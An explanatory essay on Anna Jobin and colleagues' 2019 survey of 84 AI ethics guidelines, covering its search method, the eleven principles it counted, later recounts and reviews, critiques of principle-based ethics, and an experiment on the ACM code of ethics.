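# Anna Jobin's survey of AI ethics guidelines and later work on AI governance

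## Who Anna Jobin is and how the 84 guidelines were collected

Anna Jobin is a sociologist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland who studies how people and institutions deal with algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2019, Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Companies, ministries, professional societies and campaign groups were then publishing guidelines on how AI should be developed or used, but there was no central database of them. The three researchers gathered 84 guidelines, tagged their contents by theme, and counted how many named each ethical principle, meaning a broad value such as transparency or privacy. Five principles each appeared in more than half of the guidelines, though their meaning varied considerably between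 documents. The reliability of that result depends on which documents the team included and how they interpreted them.

### Jobin's career

Jobin earned a first degree at Fribourg in 2011, mainly in sociology, with economics and business computing. Jobin's CV then lists five years of advising clients on social media through a one-person firm in Lausanne, and a doctorate at the University of Lausanne, finished in 2019. The thesis was about search-engine advertisers, a new occupation, and how they deal with an algorithmic system, Google AdWords, through which Google sold advertising on its search pages. A later article, *Valuating words* by Jobin (2023), treats these advertisers as users of Google's system whose daily practice helps maintain Google's power over words. The approach comes from science and technology studies, a field that looks at how people's habits and interests shape technology.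 It carries over fairly naturally to ethics guidelines, which people also write for particular reasons.

After two years as a visiting researcher at Cornell and Tufts, Jobin worked at ETH Zurich from 2018 to 2020, when the survey took place. From February 2021 to January 2024 she was at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, where, according to the institute's profile of her, she worked on an international project about how AI takes shape in politics, the media and research. While still there, she started at the University of Fribourg as a senior researcher and lecturer in February 2023, and she became an assistant professor at Fribourg in July 2025. She also presides over the Federal Media Commission, which, according to the University of Fribourg's profile of her, advises the Swiss government on media policy.

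Ienca received his doctorate from Basel in 2018. According to the Technical University of Munich's *NewIn*, he has been professor of the ethics of AI and neuroscience there since 2023. Vayena has been professor of bioethics at ETH Zurich since 2017 and, according to SNF Nostos' *Effy Vayena*, directs its Health Ethics and Policy Lab. All three did the study in that lab.

### Soft law, and why there was suddenly so much of it

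The guidelines are soft law, meaning principles and codes that aim to steer conduct but are not legally binding, unlike hard law such as statutes and ratified treaties. A company that ignores its own AI principles mostly risks embarrassment rather than a court case. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), defines soft law as documents that nobody can enforce but that can still influence decisions in much the way binding rules do.

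Very little of this soft law on AI existed before 2017. The preprint of the study, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*, lists all the guidelines. The oldest is a set of robotics principles that a British research council issued in April 2011. Nine more followed by the end of 2016. The other 74, or 88% of the sample, came later, if eight undated guidelines are counted as recent, which seems right for most of them. In an interview that ran in Naratek's *The world is divided over ethical artificial intelligence*, Jobin told the news agency Keystone-SDA that guidelines had sprung up like mushrooms. The team wanted to know where the guidelines came from and which principles they included.

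Jobin and colleagues begin their explanation of the surge in AI ethics guidelines with public fears that AI would take people's jobs, that criminals or hostile states would misuse it, and that biased systems would treat people unfairly with nobody held accountable. Governments and international bodies responded by appointing expert committees, including the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and an advisory council in Singapore. They often asked these committees to draft policy documents, which accounts for part of the surge. Companies whose business relies on AI also published principles, including Google and SAP in 2018, as did professional associations and NGOs such as Amnesty International. There was also more to govern, since AI research and the market for AI had both grown steeply.

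A less flattering explanation is that organisations wrote guidelines to influence which problems count as ethical ones. Jobin and colleagues interpret the effort so many organisations put in as a sign that they wanted an ethics of AI to suit their own priorities. They also report critics' earlier charge that companies used voluntary principles to turn social problems into technical ones or to escape regulation altogether. A year later, Ienca and Vayena wrote more bluntly that, because private firms have a conflict of interest, there is a particular risk that someone will promote self-regulation to bypass binding rules. Looking back on 2019, AI Myths' *ethics guidelines will save us* describes both enthusiasm for ethics as a way to govern AI without stifling innovation and a backlash against guidelines as a ruse.

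The team could not distinguish these motives because it read finished texts, and sincere and cynical guideline writers may well use the same words.

### The search, step by step

Guidelines are grey literature, meaning reports and policy papers that appear outside academic journals and are not indexed in scholarly databases, so no single query finds them all. The team therefore ran a scoping review, a structured search that summarizes what a body of literature contains without grading its quality. They adapted their protocol from PRISMA, a set of reporting rules, common in medicine, that require reviewers to show how many documents they found, dropped and kept at each stage. They piloted the protocol before the real search.

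They began with four web pages that collected links on AI ethics and policy. One was by the philosopher Paula Boddington, one by the roboticist Alan Winfield, and two were by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. These pages yielded 68 documents, of which 30 met the team's rules. Removing duplicates left 27.

The team then searched Google for six phrases: "AI principles", "AI guidelines" and "ethical AI", and the same three with "artificial intelligence" written out. They logged out of their accounts, deleted their cookies and browsed privately to minimize how much Google tailored the results. They opened the first 30 results for each phrase and found ten new guidelines, plus three more through articles among those results. They then checked up to the 200th result for each phrase, another 1,020 links in total, and found 15 more.

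Third, the team followed citations, searching the text and references of every guideline they had for mentions of others until they found nothing new. This added 17 guidelines. Finally, they kept watching for new publications during the analysis, until 23 April 2019, and added 12 more.

| Step | New guidelines | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Four link collections | 27 | 27 |
| Google, first 30 results for each phrase | 10 | 37 |
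| Articles among those results | 3 | 40 |
| Google, results 31 to 200 | 15 | 55 |
| Following citations | 17 | 72 |
| Recent additions, to 23 April 2019 | 12 | 84 |

The 15 guidelines from deep in the Google results are a bit worrying. The team found more new guidelines there than in the top 30 results, which suggests that many guidelines rank badly and that some rank even lower. Following citations only partly makes up for this, because it finds documents that other issuers know about and mention. An obscure guideline from a small organisation could be missed at every step. The late additions were clearly worthwhile. They include the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* from the European Commission's expert group, dated 8 April 2019, which an earlier cut-off would have missed.

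### What counted as a guideline

The team included only documents issued by institutions, not texts by individual authors. Each document had to be about AI, either by name or through an equivalent such as "machine learning" or "algorithms"; texts on robots qualified only if they treated AI as part of robotics. Each also had to express a moral stance, by being presented as a set of principles, stating what people should do, or committing its issuer to certain values. When only part of a long report did this, the team used only that part, such as the section proposing an "AI Code" in the British House of Lords report on AI.

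They excluded books, blog articles, journalism, academic papers, videos, official standards and legislation. Without legislation, the sample contains only soft law, so it can't be used to estimate how much hard law on AI existed in 2019.

Finally, the document had to be available in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, because those were the languages the researchers spoke.

### From 3,457 codes to eleven principles

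The team then coded the 84 very different texts, tagging passages with labels so that themes could be grouped and counted. One researcher did the first pass alone, reading all the relevant text and creating labels along the way instead of starting from a fixed list. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 were about ethical principles. The other 2,277 dealt with matters such as data quality, the risks of AI, the people affected, and tools like audits or certification.

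Two researchers then sorted the codes into categories and the categories into broader groups. They used existing ethics literature to name and arrange the groups of ethical codes, which is why terms from medical ethics, such as non-maleficence (the duty to avoid causing harm), appear in the results. They put mentions of "safety" or "security" under non-maleficence even if the guideline didn't use that word. Two researchers whose main expertise was in ethics checked the categories for consistency. The team merged two of the original 13 categories into others with nearly the same meaning, leaving the eleven principles in the published results.

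"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" presents independent work by two reviewers as protection against subjective bias. By the paper's own description, this fits the sorting of codes better than the first pass, when passages were tagged. A second person can move a badly placed code but is unlikely to notice a passage that nobody tagged. The paper also doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed. This probably matters little for a common theme like transparency, but more for rare themes, where a handful of missed passages would noticeably change the count.

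### Who wrote the guidelines, and where

Private companies issued 19 of the guidelines, government agencies 18, academic and research institutions nine, and intergovernmental or supranational organisations eight. Non-profits and professional associations issued seven each, and alliances of companies issued four. A research alliance, a science foundation, a federation of trade unions and a political party issued one each. Four came from mixed groups, and the team could not classify the remaining four. If company alliances are counted with the private sector and intergovernmental or supranational organisations with the public sector, the private sector issued 23 and the public sector 26.

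These are counts of documents, though, and some organisations appear more than once. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has three annual reports on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Intel have two entries each, and so does the engineers' association IEEE, with two successive versions of the same text. Organisations with more entries therefore have more influence on the totals.

Issuers addressed 24 of the 84 guidelines to their own staff, members or organisation and 27 to several audiences, while 13 had no stated audience. Only five were specifically for the private sector.

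Jobin and colleagues found that the most guidelines came from the United States, followed by the United Kingdom. Together, the two countries accounted for 34, about 40% of the sample. Japan had four, and Germany, France and Finland had three each. Canada, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries with one. They counted 19 for the European Union, 13 from member states and six from EU-level bodies, but left out Britain, which was still a member in 2019. Including Britain would put the EU well ahead of the United States. The EU-level group also includes a charter from the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation.

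African and South American countries are represented only through international organisations. Jobin told Science|Business that "the global south is missing in the landscape" (*Who should write the rules for AI?*, 2019). She worried that, since cultures may differ in their attitudes to AI, regulations or treaties that grow out of the existing guidelines could overlook the views of regions that have not written any. "We cannot just ask everyone to take it once it's all decided," she said. She wanted a more bottom-up process and pointed to a long public consultation in Montreal as a possible model. Science|Business found the skew unsurprising, given that most AI development was happening in rich countries, and mentioned that Kenya had started its own work.

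The search method may explain some of the gap. The team could not include guidelines that existed only in Spanish or Portuguese, which rules out most of what a South American ministry would publish for its own citizens. China is also missing from the list. Language is a weaker explanation for Africa, where many governments publish in English or French. The gap there is more likely to be real, or at least to reflect documents that few others cited. The sample is decent evidence of who was prominent in the debate that Europeans and North Americans could read, but weaker evidence that nobody elsewhere was writing guidelines.

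Jobin and her co-authors conceded part of this. They said that a language bias may have tilted the sample towards English, and that searching for grey literature is harder to repeat, and more open to bias, than searching a journal database. They were also concerned about Google's personalised results, though they thought the breadth of the search reduced the problem. They accepted that new guidelines might appear after they stopped looking, and some soon did. Jobin told Science|Business that the count had passed 90 by September 2019.

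## What the guidelines agreed on and where they differed

No ethical principle appears in all 84 guidelines. Transparency appears in the most, 73, and solidarity in the fewest, six. The last column of the table lists some of the terms that Jobin and colleagues grouped under each of the eleven principles.

| Principle | Guidelines (of 84) | Share | Some of the terms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure |
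| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | equality, bias, discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | safety, security, harm, precaution, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | benefits, well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, self-determination, empowerment |
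| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy, resources |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

### How much convergence there was

The team reported convergence on the first five principles because each appeared in more than half of the guidelines, which meant at least 43. Half is a natural threshold, but the number of principles that qualify depends on it. Privacy appeared in 47 guidelines and beneficence, the duty to do good, in 41, so two more guidelines that mentioned well-being or the common good would have raised the count to six. With a threshold of two thirds, privacy would drop out, and with three quarters only transparency and justice would remain. Since one researcher did the initial tagging alone, a shortfall of two documents is a weak reason to exclude beneficence.

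Jobin and colleagues pooled guidelines from 2011 to 2019 and did not compare the earlier ones with the later ones. Their totals show how common each principle was but not whether it was becoming more common, so they are not evidence that organisations were moving closer together, which the word "convergence" also suggests.

Given the five totals, it is possible that no guideline mentions all five principles. Of the 84 guidelines, 73 mention transparency and 68 mention justice. These add up to 141, which is 57 more than the whole sample, so at least 57 guidelines, a solid majority, must mention both. For the top four principles, the guaranteed overlap falls to nine, because 11 guidelines leave out transparency, 16 justice, 24 non-maleficence and 24 responsibility, and these could be 75 different guidelines. Thirty-seven guidelines leave out privacy, which brings the total omissions to 112,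 enough for every guideline to lack at least one of the five.

The number of guidelines with all five principles could therefore be anywhere from zero to 47, so the totals don't establish that any single guideline endorses all five. Zero is very unlikely, though, because long, general guidelines tend to cover many principles. For the same reason, the number is probably higher than the roughly 17 we would expect if the principles appeared independently of one another. The average guideline mentions 5.3 of the eleven principles.

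The categories also differ in breadth, which affects the ranking. Justice includes equality, bias, diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision. A company's call for a more diverse workforce and a regulator's call for citizens to be able to appeal both count towards its total of 68. Trust and dignity each include only the word itself. The sorting may lower solidarity's count the most, since the team filed terms about access and distribution under justice, and many people would call a fair distribution of AI's benefits solidarity.

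### One word, several demands

Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines differed on what a principle means, why it matters, to whom or what it applies, and how to carry it out. They found these differences for all eleven principles, including the most popular one.

Some issuers used "transparency" to mean that people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its results, while others meant that organisations should publish more about what they do. An organisation can do either without the other, for example by releasing the source code of a system that nobody can interpret, or by explaining a decision to a customer but publishing nothing. The issuers who wanted disclosure also disagreed about what should be disclosed. Between them, they asked for information on whether AI is in use, its source code, its use of data, the evidence for using it, its limitations, the relevant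 laws, who is responsible for it, how much money has been invested in it, and its possible impact.

The guidelines also differed on who should be able to get an explanation. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from a coalition of campaign groups, give every individual a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) require an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, but only where an autonomous system takes part in judicial decisions. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, wanted workers to have a right to demand transparency about decisions and the underlying algorithms, according to a summary in ISSA's *Ethical artificial intelligence*. An explanation that satisfies a specialist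 auditor could be useless to someone who has been refused a loan, and an explanation meant for either of them may not help a shop steward who wants to know how software allocates shifts.

Under the British robotics principles of 2011, reprinted in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), designers should make a robot's machine nature transparent so that nobody can use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. The worry was that a family might pay for things a toy robot supposedly needs. This demand is reasonable, but a manufacturer could meet it with a label and a public register, without explaining any of the robot's decisions.

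Issuers most often wanted transparency in order to minimise harm and improve AI. Some gave legal reasons, others hoped it would foster trust, and a few connected it with public participation and democracy. These reasons affect what an organisation would have to do. A firm that mainly wants its customers' trust could decide that a friendly web page is enough, but someone who wants to contest a decision in court needs records.

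Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from private companies. An audit usually lets an outsider examine a system, but a company can build a technical tool by itself. Each group favoured the method it was best placed to control, though this doesn't prove bad faith, since engineers naturally think of engineering answers. On justice, private companies referred much less to discrimination, which is illegal in many settings, than to fairness or to bias, which sounds more like a fault that a developer can fix.

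Responsibility is, if anything, vaguer. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely define it, despite frequent references to "responsible AI". Depending on the guideline, the responsible party is the developer, the designer, the institution that uses the system or the industry as a whole. Some issuers wanted to settle legal liability in advance, for example in contracts, while others focused on remedies for people who have been harmed. Still others wanted to look at the processes that lead to harm, or to protect whistleblowers and teach ethics to engineers.

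The issuers disagreed on whether an AI system can itself be responsible. The accounting software company Sage, in *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* (2017), wanted AI to be accountable for its actions and decisions "just like humans". In the British robotics principles, Boden and colleagues call robots tools and insist that if one breaks the law, the legal and moral responsibility always lies with one or more human beings. They suggest a register like the one for cars, so that an injured person at least has somewhere to start in finding out who is responsible. Their view is much easier to apply, because it's unclear what it would mean to hold a chatbot to account if nobody can fine it or make it pay damages. Jobin and colleagues cite six guidelines for the view that only humans are ultimately responsible, and only Sage's for the opposing view.

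### Principles that conflict

An organisation that accepted all eleven principles would still have to choose between them. The clearest conflict that Jobin and colleagues describe is between fairness and privacy. Many issuers wanted larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but many also wanted to protect privacy and autonomy by giving individuals more control over their data, including the freedom to withhold it. If a diagnostic system makes more mistakes with patients from a small minority, the obvious remedy is to collect more medical records from that minority, whose members may have good reasons not to hand them over.

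This conflict can arise within a single document. The team cites Microsoft's 2018 advice to chatbot developers both for stressing the quality of training data and for data minimisation, the practice of collecting as little personal data as possible. A developer can sometimes do both, for instance with statistical techniques that hide individuals in a dataset, but past some point improving one weakens the other. The guidelines don't settle which principle should take priority or how to resolve such conflicts.

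Some issuers held that AI should never cause foreseeable harm, while others accepted that some harm is unavoidable and wanted organisations to assess and reduce it. A strict reading of the first position would rule out self-driving cars even if they injured fewer people than human drivers do, because they will certainly injure someone. The second position allows them, but as Jobin and colleagues point out, the outcome of weighing risks against benefits depends on who does the weighing and whose well-being they have in mind. The guidelines differ widely on whose well-being to consider. Companies often mentioned benefits for their customers, other issuers wrote about society or humanity, and the University of Montreal's Montreal Declaration includes all sentient creatures.

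Openness and safety can also conflict. OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation, said in its April 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns. The British roboticists had already asked whether there should be limits to what is openly available, since amateur hackers might obtain software that controls physical machines.

### Trust, harm and the neglected principles

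Trust appears in 28 of the guidelines, a third of the total, but not always as something to increase. Several issuers, mostly companies, wanted to build public trust in AI through education and awareness. A French research alliance, in its 2014 recommendations on robotics, warned against trusting AI too much. Jobin and colleagues discuss both under the same heading, so the count doesn't show how many organisations wanted people to trust AI more. They consider it an open moral question whether anybody should promote such trust, because people who trust a product may scrutinise its makers less. The public needs to trust the systems that deserve it, and a general campaign for trust doesn't help people identify them.

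Sixty guidelines mention avoiding harm and 41 mention doing good, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Jobin and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect negativity bias, the human tendency to give more weight to bad things than to good ones. They add that issuers may also have wanted to restrain developers. They saw the same attitude toward privacy, dignity and autonomy, which the guidelines treat mostly as things to preserve in spite of AI and seldom as things that AI could promote. Some of the gap between the two counts probably also arises because the harm category includes "safety" and "security", and almost any technology company will promise its customers a secure product.

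Sustainability, dignity and solidarity received the least attention. Jobin and colleagues were most concerned about sustainability, because AI needs a great deal of computing power and therefore energy, though they also thought AI could help protect ecosystems. They noticed that the World Economic Forum had made the point about ecosystems in a report on AI and the environment, but not in the guideline they counted, which was about discrimination. An organisation may therefore care about an issue but address it elsewhere. The few guidelines that mention solidarity mostly discuss it in connection with jobs, and call for a strong social safety net or for sharing AI's benefits to preserve social cohesion.

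### Where AI safety appears

AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Guidelines in the sample address it, though the totals don't show this. Several of the Asilomar principles are directly about it. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to design highly autonomous systems so that their goals align with human values, and to avoid cutting corners on safety to beat competitors. It also wanted planning for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves.

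OpenAI's Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This commitment is far more specific than most in the sample, but it was also easy to drop. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), did not repeat it in *Our principles*, a new set of principles for the company. He expected only that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

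*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) mostly doesn't belong in the same group, though it may appear to. It studied people who deliberately use AI to attack others, and expressly left unintended harm to the field of AI safety. It also set aside the danger of a race to the bottom on safety. Jobin and colleagues list the report's four main recommendations as the guideline, and none of these is about keeping control of an AI system. The report recommends that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers take seriously that others can misuse their work. It also recommends borrowing good practice from fields such as computer security and bringing more kinds of experts into the discussion.

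The Public Voice wanted institutions to have a duty to shut down any AI system that humans can no longer control. This is one of the plainest rules on control, though it comes from a document with a much broader purpose. The
explanatory notes describe the duty as the "ultimate statement of accountability", so a rule about losing control could easily be classified under responsibility instead of non-maleficence.

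Jobin and colleagues report that the guidelines interpret harm mainly as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Their list of rarer interpretations includes loss of skills and psychological damage, but not loss of control or human extinction. The themes they used to sort risks include malfunction, misuse, deception and an arms race, but not loss of control. They do mention aligning AI with human values, but as a way of doing good, and they cite guidelines from Dubai's government and IEEE for it. The harm category also includes the term "non-subversion". It probably comes from the Asilomar principle of that name, which asks those who control powerful AI not to undermine the civic processes on which society depends, so the term is probably not about AI escaping human control.

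Sixty of the guidelines (71%) mention non-maleficence, but a guideline counts towards that total whether it mentions data security or existential risk. The figure therefore doesn't measure support for AI safety. To find out how many organisations were worried about losing control of AI in 2019, a reader would have to go back to the documents.

### What the team recommended

Jobin and colleagues wanted the next step after formulating principles to be putting them into practice. They thought organisations should agree on procedures as well as values, with intergovernmental bodies mediating and everyone affected contributing. They also wanted issuers to clarify how their guidelines relate to existing law, and they hoped for a better fit between soft law and hard law.

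Jobin and her colleagues argued that harmonising AI ethics guidelines should not sacrifice cultural and moral pluralism, so the world would need some way of deliberating about disagreements between regions. This is the hardest part of their programme, and they didn't say who would run such a process or what would happen if a region rejected its result. A common rule on, say, facial recognition has to permit it or restrict it, and either choice will override somebody's values.

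The team's other proposals were more modest. Technical standards such as IEEE's could translate principles into practice, although the team wasn't sure whether they would influence individual engineers or only policymakers. Ethics review boards, which already vet medical research, could assess AI in academic studies. But most AI in use belongs to companies and governments, and the team acknowledged that the boards would need much wider powers to cover it.

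Ienca told Science|Business that a general international treaty on AI was unlikely, judging by past experience, though countries might agree on individual issues. He also thought that many committees had worked from general principles with too little hard data about specific AI systems. He said the study was "not a conclusion".

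## How later surveys, critics and laws bear on the findings

Ienca and Vayena repeated the count within a year for a committee on AI at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. Brazilian researchers later surveyed more than twice as many guidelines as the 2019 study and sorted them differently. Meanwhile, critics questioned whether agreement on principles achieves anything, and lawmakers began to write some of the principles into binding rules.

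### The 2020 recount

Ienca and Vayena searched in February 2020 and found 116 documents. They started from four existing collections, including the 2019 study, then checked the websites of 45 leading AI companies and searched the wider web. They added Spanish and Dutch to the languages covered and left out intergovernmental organisations.

| Principle | Documents (of 116) | Share | Change from 2019, in percentage points |
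|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 101 | 87% | 0 |
| Justice and fairness | 97 | 84% | +3 |
| Non-maleficence | 84 | 72% | +1 |
| Responsibility | 79 | 68% | −3 |
| Privacy | 74 | 64% | +8 |
| Beneficence | 58 | 50% | +1 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 48 | 41% | +1 |
| Trust | 41 | 35% | +2 |
| Sustainability | 20 | 17% | +1 |
| Dignity | 20 | 17% | +2 |
| Solidarity | 10 | 9% | +1 |

The results are almost identical to the earlier ones but only weakly confirm them. Ienca and Vayena sorted the texts into the eleven categories from 2019 instead of building new ones, so they were unlikely to produce a different list. The two samples probably also shared many documents. The 2019 sample had 76 guidelines from issuers other than intergovernmental bodies, and if all of them carried over, they would make up about two thirds of the new sample.

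Ienca and Vayena write of "growing agreement" around the top five principles, but only privacy rose by more than three points, and responsibility fell. A different mix of documents could easily explain both changes. Beneficence appears in exactly half of the documents, so if one more had included it, six principles would have had a majority instead of five.

In the recount, 62 of the documents, just over half, explicitly call for respecting or promoting human rights. China, absent from the 2019 survey, has three documents, and Russia and Mexico have one each, but no African or South American country has any of its own. Publication peaked in 2018 and fell in 2019, so the original team did its survey near the peak.

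### Eleven principles or seventeen

A team based mainly at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil provided a more independent test. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries, written in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Most came from two public inventories of guidelines, and the rest from web searches. Team members each read a share of the documents and recorded the principles they found, using a list drawn from earlier surveys. One person then checked all the work for consistency.

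The team started with a list of 17 entries and finished with 17 groups of principles, but the two lists differed. The team merged accessibility, inclusion and diversity into one group, folded auditability into transparency and dropped solidarity as a separate entry. It added children's rights, education, labour rights and truthfulness. A principle got its own group only if it appeared more than ten times and could not be merged into another group without changing that group's description. Under the first rule, the 2019 list would have had ten principles, because solidarity appeared in only six guidelines.

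The top five principles in Corrêa and colleagues' survey were transparency, reliability and safety, justice, privacy, and accountability. Four of these match the 2019 list. Non-maleficence dropped out of the top five mainly because Corrêa and colleagues classified the ideas it covered differently.

| Term in a guideline | Where Jobin and colleagues put it | Where Corrêa and colleagues put it |
|---|---|---|
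| Safety, security | Non-maleficence | Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness |
| Trust | Trust | Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness |
| Avoiding harm | Non-maleficence | Beneficence and non-maleficence |
| Doing good | Beneficence | Beneficence and non-maleficence |
| Diversity, accessibility | Justice and fairness | Diversity, inclusion, pluralism and accessibility |
| Consent | Freedom and autonomy | Privacy |

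In Jobin's 2019 survey, 71% of guidelines mentioned non-maleficence. In the later review, beneficence and non-maleficence together appear in 34% of the American documents, while reliability and safety appear in 78% of the whole sample. The American figure is probably lower because the later review counted "safety" and "security" under a different heading, not because American organisations had lost interest in avoiding harm.

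The number of principles a survey finds depends partly on the researchers' choices. Corrêa and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, who sorted 36 prominent documents into eight themes and found fairness and non-discrimination in every document. A principle can appear in every document when the categories are broader and the sample is smaller and more selective. Transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability are very common under all these methods, which is a less exact but safer claim than "five principles".

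Corrêa and colleagues complained that none of the earlier surveys had released data that would let others replicate the results, so they published their own dataset and code. This is an improvement because a sceptic can look up how each document defines a principle and regroup the definitions. They found the same kind of disagreement over what principles mean as in 2019. For example, an internet users' organisation treated fairness as giving everyone socio-economic opportunities, while a New Zealand forum treated it as not causing unjust harm.

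Corrêa and colleagues' sample also helps explain why some regions were missing in 2019. Searching in Spanish and Portuguese produced only seven documents from Latin America, so language was at most part of the reason. The sample included one document from Africa. Yet they point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection and privacy laws, and that African scholars were publishing on AI ethics. A survey of guidelines misses this kind of activity in law and scholarship.

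### Whether AI safety has gained ground

Corrêa and colleagues classified each document by the kind of impact its issuer was worried about. About 47% dealt mainly with present problems such as discrimination and opacity, 52% with both present and longer-term problems, and 1.5% to 2% mainly with long-term ones such as misaligned artificial general intelligence. They found the lack of attention to AI safety alarming.

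The lowest figure exaggerates the neglect, because a guideline that discussed both biased hiring software and human extinction would be counted in the 52%. But the 52% also includes documents about job losses, environmental damage and interference in elections, so it doesn't measure concern about AI safety either. The true share of guidelines that address loss of control is between the two figures, and these categories don't narrow it down much.

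There is better evidence that researchers have come to pay more attention to long-term risks. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared a smaller set of prominent guidelines and, as Corrêa and colleagues report, criticised them for leaving out long-term risks such as the safety of artificial general intelligence. Hagendorff's 2024 review of scholarly literature, *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, described a field that had begun by reacting to technologies already in use and had become increasingly proactive about harms from misaligned general AI. Guidelines may also have come to pay more attention to these risks, but the 200-document review can't show this, since 129 of its documents date from 2017 to 2019.

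### The case against principles

Even if the agreement is real, it might make no difference. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the field had borrowed its principles from medical ethics without the institutions that make them work there. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. They belong to an old profession with settled ideas of good practice, use tested methods to apply principles to cases, and can lose their licences. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users, come from many backgrounds, and rarely answer to a professional body. Mittelstadt warned against celebrating a consensus that may hide deep political and moral disagreement.

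This objection applies directly to the 2019 study, in which Jobin and her colleagues took the names of several categories from medical ethics. A guideline can contain the word "non-maleficence", or wording that a researcher puts in that category, even if nobody can enforce it.

Luke Munn went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), arguing that the principles are meaningless, because people can interpret them in incompatible ways; isolated, because the industry and the education of engineers largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to those who break them. Hagendorff had made a similar complaint about enforcement in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, writing that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims" (quoted in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*).

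Much of this was already in the 2019 paper. Jobin and colleagues had documented the conflicting interpretations, called for a move from principles to practice, and reported the suspicion that firms used soft law to avoid regulation. Corrêa and colleagues cite them, along with Mittelstadt and Hagendorff, among those who had said that principles are not enough. Mittelstadt mainly added an explanation of why the gap between principles and practice might be hard to close, and Munn mainly added the much stronger conclusion that the principles are useless.

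Firms are suspected of ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments to look responsible or to head off regulation, without changing their conduct. Ienca and Vayena cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, who observed that the private sector shapes much of the discussion of AI ethics. Corrêa and colleagues note that the industry was quick to propose its own rules once the public demanded accountability, though they allow that many of the promises may be genuine. Identifying the genuine ones would require evidence of what companies did before and after publishing them.

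### An experiment with software developers

Some experimental evidence exists on the narrower question of whether reading a code of ethics changes what a developer would do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

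Every participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals that the ACM code was central to the company's culture. They also showed this group a short version of the code and linked to the full text. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most of them adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum or from an earlier study, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

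The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The researchers repeated the analysis with only those students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page, and again found no significant difference.

In some scenarios, the code could make little difference because nearly everyone chose the same option without it. When the choice was between copying work data to a personal drive and staying late at the office, 27 of the 29 students with the code and 32 of the 34 without it chose to stay late. Other scenarios divided people more evenly. On collecting user data, 52% of students with the code chose the second option, against 35% without it, and among professionals the figures were 59% and 46%. Chance could produce gaps of this size in such small groups. By a rough calculation, the professional sample was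 large enough to reliably detect only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more on an evenly split question. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it provides little evidence about whether the code had a modest one.

Participants in the comparison group had also heard that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal, rather than with no mention of ethics. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that it measured intentions. They also cite several studies in other fields in which a code did reduce unethical choices, and two that found no effect. The result doesn't necessarily apply to all AI guidelines, because many address governments or whole companies and might work by changing procedures, even if no engineer reads them.

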